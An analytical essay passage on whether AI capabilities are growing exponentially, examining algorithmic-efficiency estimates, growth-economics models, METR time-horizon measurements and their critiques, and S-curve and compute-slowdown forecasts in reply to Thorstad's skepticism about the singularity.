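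The weak point is $k$, because small changes in it greatly alter the yearly factor, $e^{0.30/k}$. Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families of models, all from Meta. One family implied a fourfold gain a year and another a twentyfold gain. Their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

Other estimates vary at least as widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter of personal views, Anson Ho found published figures from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess was ten times, with an 80% interval of two to fifty, though he warned that it might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times, but it tracks the least compute anyone has needed to match a level of ability. Developers catching up can learn from the leaders, so this rate may be a poor guide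 to how fast the leaders advance.

With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows fiftyfold. Ho's interval for efficiency alone widens this to between ten and 250 times a year. Over five years, the low rate compounds to a factor of 100,000 and the high one to nearly a trillion. Any single growth rate for effective compute is therefore a choice from a very wide range, and that choice also affects whether compute or algorithms look more important. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded that better algorithms had mattered less than compute over the previous decade. Ho's more recent guess of tenfold a year would make them matter more than compute.

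Treating the two factors as independent is also a problem. At a tenfold gain a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have broadly similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of such gains. They began with an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Then they removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature for less than another tenfold.

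Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more at larger scale. In the experiments Epoch AI describes, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network, when training used $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Extending the trend to $10^{23}$ operations gives a factor of over 20,000, but this is a very long extrapolation, since the largest experiment used only about $10^{18}$. If the figure is roughly right, developers made a few important discoveries and then got more out of them by buying more compute. Part of what researchers count as algorithmic progress would then stop if compute stopped growing.

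Ho thinks better data explains much of the remainder. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often artificial text, and they spend heavily on training material aimed at particular skills. This input, too, requires continued spending.

### Why harder ideas don't stop the growth

Thorstad's evidence that good ideas become harder to find may seem to rule out years of rapid progress. A simple version of an equation from growth economics shows why it doesn't. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI methods and $R$ the research input, meaning researchers and the compute they use for experiments. Then

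$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g = \frac{\theta R}{A^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, steady research makes efficiency grow exponentially. If $\beta$ is positive, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\beta}$ times as much research as the one before.

Suppose that research input grows exponentially at a rate $n$. The growth rate $g$ settles at the point where the input rises exactly as fast as the difficulty, so that $n = \beta g$, and therefore

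$$g = \frac{n}{\beta}$$

Efficiency keeps growing exponentially even though every idea is harder to find than the last. Now suppose that research input stays frozen at its starting level. The solution becomes

$$A(t) = A_0\,(1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the moment of the freeze. This is polynomial growth. Efficiency still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

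Moore's law illustrates the difference. The research effort behind it rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.19. Each doubling took 14% more effort than the previous one, and effort that grew by 7% a year kept the doublings coming every two years. If the industry had kept its effort at the 1971 level, the equation implies that the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, with the doubling time stretching from two years to nearly eight. This estimate is rough because it assumes that difficulty rises at a constant rate and that twice the effort always gives twice the progress.

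So harder ideas make the continuation premise conditional on inputs from outside the AI systems, but they don't refute it. Companies and their investors have to keep buying more chips, hiring more researchers and paying for more data. If AI did the research, $R$ would grow along with $A$, and the equation would describe recursive self-improvement. The scaling reply excludes that possibility, so its advocates can't expect the growth to sustain itself. Growth would slow once these inputs stopped increasing, which is a real prospect given the limits on money, power and data.

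The slowdown would be larger on the capability scale. Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by about 0.55 a year, and they estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if training compute stayed fixed. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many methods help only at larger scale, 0.3 is too high. If research input also stayed fixed, the score would rise only with the logarithm of time.

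### The objection that exponential inputs buy linear gains

Thorstad's evidence of linear gains comes from a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would be about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which he thinks many readers will find implausible. He challenges anyone who rejects these measures to supply others that show consistent exponential gains, and says that nobody has done so. He also thinks that saying improvements have been getting harder only moves the problem elsewhere.

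In a footnote on scaling laws, Thorstad notes that a power law with a small exponent gives slower growth than the hyperbolic growth Bostrom needs, and slower even than the proportional growth in Chalmers's argument. He adds that many of the inputs can become bottlenecks, as model size and text can in the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. These are sound objections to the singularity hypothesis. With an exponent of 0.05, 33 million times the compute would cut the loss by less than 60%.

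The scaling reply, however, requires only steady progress. Chess skill is measured in Elo points. A player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and with an 800-point lead the ratio is a hundred to one. A linear rise in Elo therefore improves the odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Human champions also improve slowly, so a program that gains points at a constant rate will overtake them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without an intelligence explosion in chess.

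Whether progress counts as linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rose roughly linearly over time and with the logarithm of training compute, much as Thorstad would expect. The score was closely related to a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured in skilled human working time. But each extra unit of score corresponded to a horizon about 40 times as long, so the same steady progress looks exponential in hours of work. The time horizon is the kind of measure Thorstad asked for, and it appeared after he published. But it is no more authoritative than the score, and Ho and colleagues call such ways of interpreting their numbers "fairly speculative". Calling progress linear or exponential does not show how near AI systems are to being dangerous.

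*The Scaling Paradox* examines the cost of this progress. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, so a noticeable improvement was to be expected. Ord concludes that progress has been impressive per year but poor per dollar. He also argues that better algorithms reduce the cost only by a constant factor, without improving how it scales. Gundlach and colleagues' results count against this last point, since the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. But the improved scaling exponent is still small, so Ord's main point stands.

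*Humanity in the Age of AI* uses the scaling laws to argue against the whole case for existential risk. It notes that loss has fallen smoothly across more than six orders of magnitude, without the sudden acceleration that self-improvement would cause. Its main chart shows this smooth line next to the steep curves that an intelligence explosion would produce. But the paper calculates the line by applying Kaplan's law to the growth of training compute instead of plotting measured losses, so the line would have been smooth however the models had performed.

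Another of its charts shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and Chinchilla had already reached 67.5% in 2022. Gains on any such test shrink as scores approach the maximum, even if the models are improving as fast as ever. The paper concludes that progress has come from people spending enormous resources, not from AI itself. That is very close to the no-loop premise, so a scaling advocate can accept the argument even if it succeeds.

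The usual answer is that prediction error is not the same as capability. Kaplan and colleagues raised this point themselves, noting that a smooth fall in loss may hide what seem to be qualitative changes in what a model can do. They also explained why a small fall might matter a great deal. Text is partly unpredictable, so much of the loss is unavoidable, and the useful quantity is how far the loss is above that floor. If the floor is 1.7, which was their very uncertain estimate, a fall from 2.2 to 2.0 reduces the total loss by only 9% but removes 40% of the loss that a model could possibly remove.

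This answer shows that slow gains in loss don't imply slow gains in ability. It doesn't show that abilities will arrive quickly, because the scaling law predicts only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether improvements in loss would carry over to useful tasks. Some advocates appeal to emergent abilities, which appear abruptly once a model is large enough. Thorstad accepts that emergence is real, but replies that the possibility of a sharp leap doesn't show that a leap to superintelligence has any significant probability. The same holds for dangerous abilities that fall short of superintelligence, since a forecaster who can't say which abilities will emerge, or at what scale, can't predict when they will.

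In the formula from Ho and colleagues, each fixed rise in the score multiplies the compute required. They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Repeating that gain through compute alone would take about 500 times the training compute with their average value of $k$, and roughly 200 to 6,000 times across the three families of models. Steadily rising scores will eventually pass any fixed level of ability, but only if developers can pay for the compute, and nobody has worked out which score would be dangerous.

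## How fast did measured capabilities grow, and what do the measures show?

The growth premise covers six years, in which language models went from struggling to write a coherent paragraph to writing working software. Few tests can measure such a range, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to full marks. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a scale with no top score. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and each model by the length of task it can complete.

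### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The original set had 170. According to Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of these were single actions that take a person up to thirty seconds. Another 97 were software tasks from HCAST, which take between about a minute and thirty hours, and seven were AI research tasks from RE-Bench, which take at least eight hours.

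Software engineers then make timed attempts at the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that engineers typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

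Next, each model attempts each task several times without help. How long the model takes doesn't matter. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $p$ is the model's chance of completing it, $\alpha$ is higher for more able models, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when $p$ is 50%. The 50% time horizon is therefore

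$$h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6 and a model's 50% horizon is one hour. The curve gives the model a 77% chance on a fifteen-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is twelve minutes. METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), likewise found 80% horizons about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

This fit doesn't use the models' release dates. METR plots each horizon against the release date afterwards, so the method doesn't build in the exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian make this point and do not challenge the trend, though they criticise much else about the measure.

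### What the measurements show

METR's 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025.

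METR (2026) revised the task set in January, bringing it to 228 tasks and raising the number that took at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new set, the doubling time was about six and a half months since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every 89 days amounts to about seventeenfold growth a year.

The evidence for this acceleration comes from the longest tasks, where the data are thinnest. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, and strong models solved so many of the hard tasks that few remained to show the limit of their ability. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or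 more, and warned on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

Early in 2026, a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they doubted their colleagues could devise software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, imperfectly, from very clear specifications. Such projects would take people weeks or months.

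METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new results cover much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. By the same account, the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. This figure is less certain than the earlier ones because METR estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks.

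The 2026 results also fall outside the period the growth premise covers, and AI may have helped produce them. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November that development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score on Epoch AI's dashboard, is a broader measure that uses similar statistics but doesn't convert the score into hours. As with Elo points in chess, when the score rises steadily, the odds of solving a given problem grow exponentially.

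An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's, both close to METR's latest estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured and both measures favour problems whose answers a program can check.

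### Is this the growth Thorstad said nobody had shown?

METR's time horizon looks like the measure that Thorstad challenged his opponents to produce. It has grown exponentially for more than six years, in units that a non-specialist can understand, and much faster than Moore's law, his own example of exponential growth. A thousandfold rise takes almost exactly ten doublings, so the comparison is easy to work out:

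| Growth | Doubling time | Time to rise a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad's example, at the pace of Moore's law | 2 years | 20 years |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025, first paper | about 7 months | 5.8 years |
| Time horizon since 2023, January 2026 revision | 131 days | 3.6 years |
| Time horizon since 2024, January 2026 revision | 89 days | 2.4 years |
| Time horizon, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.0 years |

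This doesn't refute Thorstad, because a model with a thousand times the horizon isn't a thousand times more intelligent. An engineer who does a one-minute task in the morning and then spends two working days on a thousand-minute project doesn't become a thousand times more intelligent in between. The project requires her to remember what she is doing, notice mistakes and recover from them.

A simplified model shows how much of the growth could come from this. Suppose that for every minute of human work a task contains, an AI has a fixed small chance $\lambda$ of making a mistake it can't recover from. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then

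$$p = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

An AI with a one-minute time horizon makes a fatal mistake about every 1.4 minutes of work on average, and one with a thousand-minute horizon makes one about every 24 hours. This thousandfold gain is entirely in reliability. An AI that made no fatal mistakes would have an infinite horizon, even if it never had an idea beyond those of an ordinary engineer. So a time horizon that rose towards infinity wouldn't by itself be a singularity in Thorstad's sense.

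The capability score from Ho and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Each unit of the score corresponds to a 40-fold longer horizon, so a thousandfold longer horizon is a rise of 1.9 units, less than twice the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Thorstad's point that performance lags behind resources also holds for the time horizon over most of the period, since the horizon grew 3.3-fold a year while training compute grew fivefold. Since 2024 the horizon has grown faster than training compute, but developers have also spent more compute on each answer, which the training figure leaves out.

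His claim about intelligence can therefore be true despite METR's data, but it doesn't undermine the growth premise, because the scaling reply is about what AI systems can do. Completing longer tasks is a real gain in capability.

### The engineers and the tasks

Witkin argues that almost nothing of substance can be learned from the chart, because METR measured human times badly. HCAST's developers recruited 140 engineers, mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff. METR used 286 of their successful attempts for 97 tasks, about three per task. He doubts that so few people from one social circle can represent software engineers in general. The recruits also earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work paid better, though METR also offered bonuses for speed.

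These are fair criticisms of the hours on the chart, but they matter much less for the growth rate. If every task took half as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon would halve and the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. An error as large as the usual difference between engineers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analyst used AI to write nearly all the code and published it for others to check.

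An error that grew with the length of the task could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to better engineers. If it had, a typical engineer would take longer on the long tasks than METR measured, and the chart would understate recent growth. If engineers paid by the hour dawdled more on long tasks than on short ones, the chart would overstate that growth.

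Memorised answers are a more serious worry for the trend. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin checked 35 of METR's 46 task families and found that 11 contained tasks with public solutions and another 10 contained tasks that were themselves public. If newer models had memorised more of these answers, some of the apparent growth would be false, but nobody has measured how much.

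The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR acknowledged this in its 2025 paper, and Witkin quotes the differences it listed: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks limit resources or penalize a single mistake, and the environment seldom changes unless the model changes it. METR also scored tasks for "messiness". No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. That is a good criticism of how people have used the chart, but the 30% figure describes models up to early 2025 and shows how capable they were, not how fast they were improving.

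### The 50% threshold

After METR added Mythos to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar. He considers reliability the central problem with generative AI, and a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it. METR also publishes an 80% version, which can give much shorter time horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

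To a large extent, a model can do some tasks of a given length nearly every time and others almost never, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if every attempt were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but in METR's data this happened in 83% of cases. Repeated attempts at a task will therefore help less than they would if attempts were independent.

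This partly supports Marcus, because a user with an unfamiliar task can't tell in advance which kind it is. But how much reliability matters depends on the use. A 50% success rate is far too low for running a payroll, but a criminal who attacks many companies can tolerate failing at half of them.

Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software. METR ran a similar test on video understanding and found little relation between how long people took and whether AI succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite another study with a similar result across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. A 16-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't show that AI can do 16 hours of work in other jobs. Marcus adds that much of the recent improvement probably came from connecting models to tools such as code interpreters, and less from making the models larger. If he is right, the growth is still real,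 but scaling explains less of it.

### Some doublings are easier than others

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for all 26 models, which converts human time into difficulty for AI:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

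The curve $f$ rises fairly steadily at most task lengths but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the curve wasn't fitting noise, they repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their estimates were more accurate than METR's on all twelve measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the corrected horizon fell outside METR's original confidence interval.

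Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, the leading models crossed most of the flat stretch, so the tenfold rise in those 21 months represents less progress than it appears to. The 18-fold rise from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 came afterwards, where the curve is steeper, so the flat stretch does not explain the recent acceleration. The acceleration could still be an artefact of another flat stretch among the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the same relationship may not hold for tasks longer than those they studied. This is hard to check because few people can spare weeks to be timed on a task.

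They also plotted each model's ability, $\alpha$, on a suitable scale without using hours, and the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR may thus have measured general ability at software tasks more accurately than it measured time. This supports the growth premise, since the exponential rise doesn't depend on exactly how human times translate into difficulty. It also means that a claim like "AI can now do a week's work" is less well supported than the claim that AI has improved at a steady rate.

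### Do the gains carry over to real work?

AI companies now publish some data on how well their models do the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of internal research tasks that its coding agents, models that write and run code on their own, completed without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The tasks came from OpenAI's own research rather than from public tests, whose answers a model could have memorised.

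Naam reaches a much less favourable conclusion from the same kind of data. He calculates that AI can handle, with 80% success, research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates that convert the Epoch index into METR's hours would put the 80% horizon at between six and nine hours, making them 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

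Part of this gap arises because METR times capable engineers who are new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster, which could leave a real gap of three- or fourfold, or about two doublings. Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's latest pace. Naam recognises that exponential growth would soon close a fixed gap, so his more important claim is that the gap is widening. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

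OpenAI's figures suggest why. A rough estimate comes from treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints of their ranges) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
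| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon barely moved. These figures lie far outside the range of the two groups, so they are only an illustration, but they fit Naam's account that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The choice of success threshold therefore partly explains both Naam's finding of slow growth, at 80%, and the impressive trend on METR's chart, at 50%.

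OpenAI warned that employees may also have started giving agents different tasks as the models improved. The data would understate progress if employees handed over harder problems, and overstate it if they learned which problems agents were good at and assigned them more of those.

An agent's success depends as much on the type of task as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments. Work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

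METR tested models' judgment directly in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report on it in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task with no automatic answer key, and its researchers didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than being useful to METR's researchers, but either way the models improved within the year.

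An earlier METR experiment also found that models had improved but still performed at a low level. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each in compute and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour, although it called the figure very uncertain. So the best models had begun to contribute to open-ended research, but by that estimate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a larger speedup.

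Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the uneven progress, since it works poorly where success is vague or takes months to confirm. The tests that show the fastest growth are close to the tasks developers train their models on. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

### What the growth premise can claim

The evidence supports rapid growth from 2019 to 2025 in AI systems' ability to complete well-specified software tasks that a program can check. Errors in measuring how long the tasks take people, along with an uneven scale, affect the hours on METR's chart more than the direction or approximate speed of the trend. The Epoch index also shows rapid growth across a wider range of tests, but it doesn't cover ordinary work.

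Nobody has a comparable series going back to 2019 for tasks that need judgment. The growth premise doesn't have to cover every ability, but advocates of the scaling reply can't use the steep trend in one kind of task as evidence about another. To get from these measurements to a system that could overpower humanity, they have to argue either that checkable skills, such as writing software and breaking into computers, would be enough, or that judgment will improve along with them.

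## Can the trend continue long enough?

Suppose that skill at checkable tasks, such as writing software or breaking into computers, would be enough to make an AI system dangerous. The continuation premise is that this skill will keep growing until it reaches the dangerous level. Critics answer that fast trends eventually flatten. Nearly all do, but how much this weakens the argument depends on how much more growth the argument needs.

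The singularity hypothesis fails if the trend flattens anywhere short of vastly superhuman intelligence. The scaling reply requires only enough doublings to get from today's systems to dangerous ones. If that takes three doublings, the trend can flatten after the fourth without undermining the reply.

Thorstad's cautionary example is a 1960 model of world population. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates covering about two thousand years:

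$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The denominator reaches zero in November 2026, when the population would become infinite. The actual population that month was about 8.3 billion.

The curve was much more accurate over shorter extrapolations. About 3 billion people were alive in 1960. The curve predicted six billion people in 1996, three years early, and eight billion in 2003, nineteen years early. Ignoring the coming slowdown therefore made little difference to predicting when the population would double, but a large difference to predicting when it would nearly triple. The example is strong evidence against extrapolating to infinity, but how much it weakens the scaling reply depends on how many doublings remain.

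### The distance to a month of work

Nobody has shown which time horizon would be dangerous. METR's researchers have used one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone, so it will do for an example. On METR's January 2026 scale, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. The number of doublings from there to a month is

$$\log_2 \frac{167 \times 60}{214} \approx 5.5$$

The date then depends on the doubling time:

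| Doubling time | Period it roughly describes | Implied horizon in September 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | since 2019 | 13 hours | autumn 2028 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 28 hours | August 2027 |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 76 hours | December 2026 |

According to press coverage of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models such as GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. That is three times what the slowest rate implied and about half of what the fastest implied. A working month is two more doublings away, which would take until spring 2027 at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or until late 2027 if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months.

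Errors in the measured horizons matter less than errors in the growth rate, as METR noted in its original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In March, for example, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake and cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut delays the one-month date by a third of a doubling time, which is 29 days at the fastest rate in the table and 67 days at the slowest. Switching between those two rates moves the date by 21 months.

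A one-month horizon may not be dangerous. A horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, is 5.6 doublings beyond a week, so AI would reach it in spring 2028 at the most recent doubling rate and at the end of 2029 at the old one. Such a horizon is also harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, notes that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. He thinks these tasks can't settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or would need the feedback a manager normally gives. Nguyen and Fithian also found that some doublings are much easier than others, so the step from a week to a year could be easier or harder than the five or six doublings before it.

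### What an S-shaped curve allows

Growth that starts out exponential and then levels off follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fitted curve's inflection point, after which growth slows in absolute terms, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

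A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of 214 minutes, so the implied ceiling is about seven hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed that ceiling in the month the paper appeared, and Claude Mythos Preview is clearly above it, with a horizon of 16 hours or more.

The fit was vulnerable because the last few models largely determined its shape. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, and GPT-2's horizon was only a few seconds, so no plausible miss on GPT-2 could outweigh a ten-minute miss on GPT-5. METR instead fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so early models count as much as late ones. The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth of the exponential's, but Ge and colleagues concede that the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

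Their second model is more useful. It treats a system's ability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning that developers add to it, each with its own S-curve. The fitted curves pass their inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last technology passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On this account, a succession of technologies sustained the long exponential trend, which will end unless somebody finds another. METR's November measurement shows no slowdown after June 2026, but a few months of noisy data could easily miss one. Ge and colleagues consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

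A short calculation shows how little the measurements exclude. On a simple S-curve with ceiling $K$, the growth rate of the horizon $h$ is

$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = r\left(1 - \frac{h}{K}\right)$$

where $r$ is the growth rate at the start. Growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling that the horizon has already covered. If the horizon is now 40 hours and the ceiling is 400, growth is only 10% slower than at first, so a doubling time that began at 3.6 months would now be 4.0. If the ceiling is 160 hours, just short of a working month, the doubling time would be 4.8 months. METR's own estimates for recent years range from 89 to 131 days, a wider gap than either slowdown would produce. The trend could therefore stop just short of a month of work, or run on for years, and today's chart would look much the same.

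### Money, power, chips and data

If the chart can't reveal a ceiling, the inputs might. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how the time horizon should respond when compute grows more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that better methods come from experiments, which also use compute. Ideas get harder to find, as in the growth equation from economics, so efficiency can keep growing exponentially only while experimental compute does. Put together, these assumptions give

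$$g_h = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

where $g_h$ and $g_C$ are the growth rates of the horizon and of compute, $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more effective compute, $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder. Everything in front of $g_C$ is constant if the past pattern holds. If compute growth halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

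Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute along roughly the same straight line in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation, and for 95% after correcting for models that had grown without a matching increase in training text. The line levelled off slightly at the top, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

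They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success it arrives seven years later than the simple trend predicts, because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown. The formula excludes the possibility that AI labour improves the methods without more compute, as does the no-loop premise if it is extended to the future.

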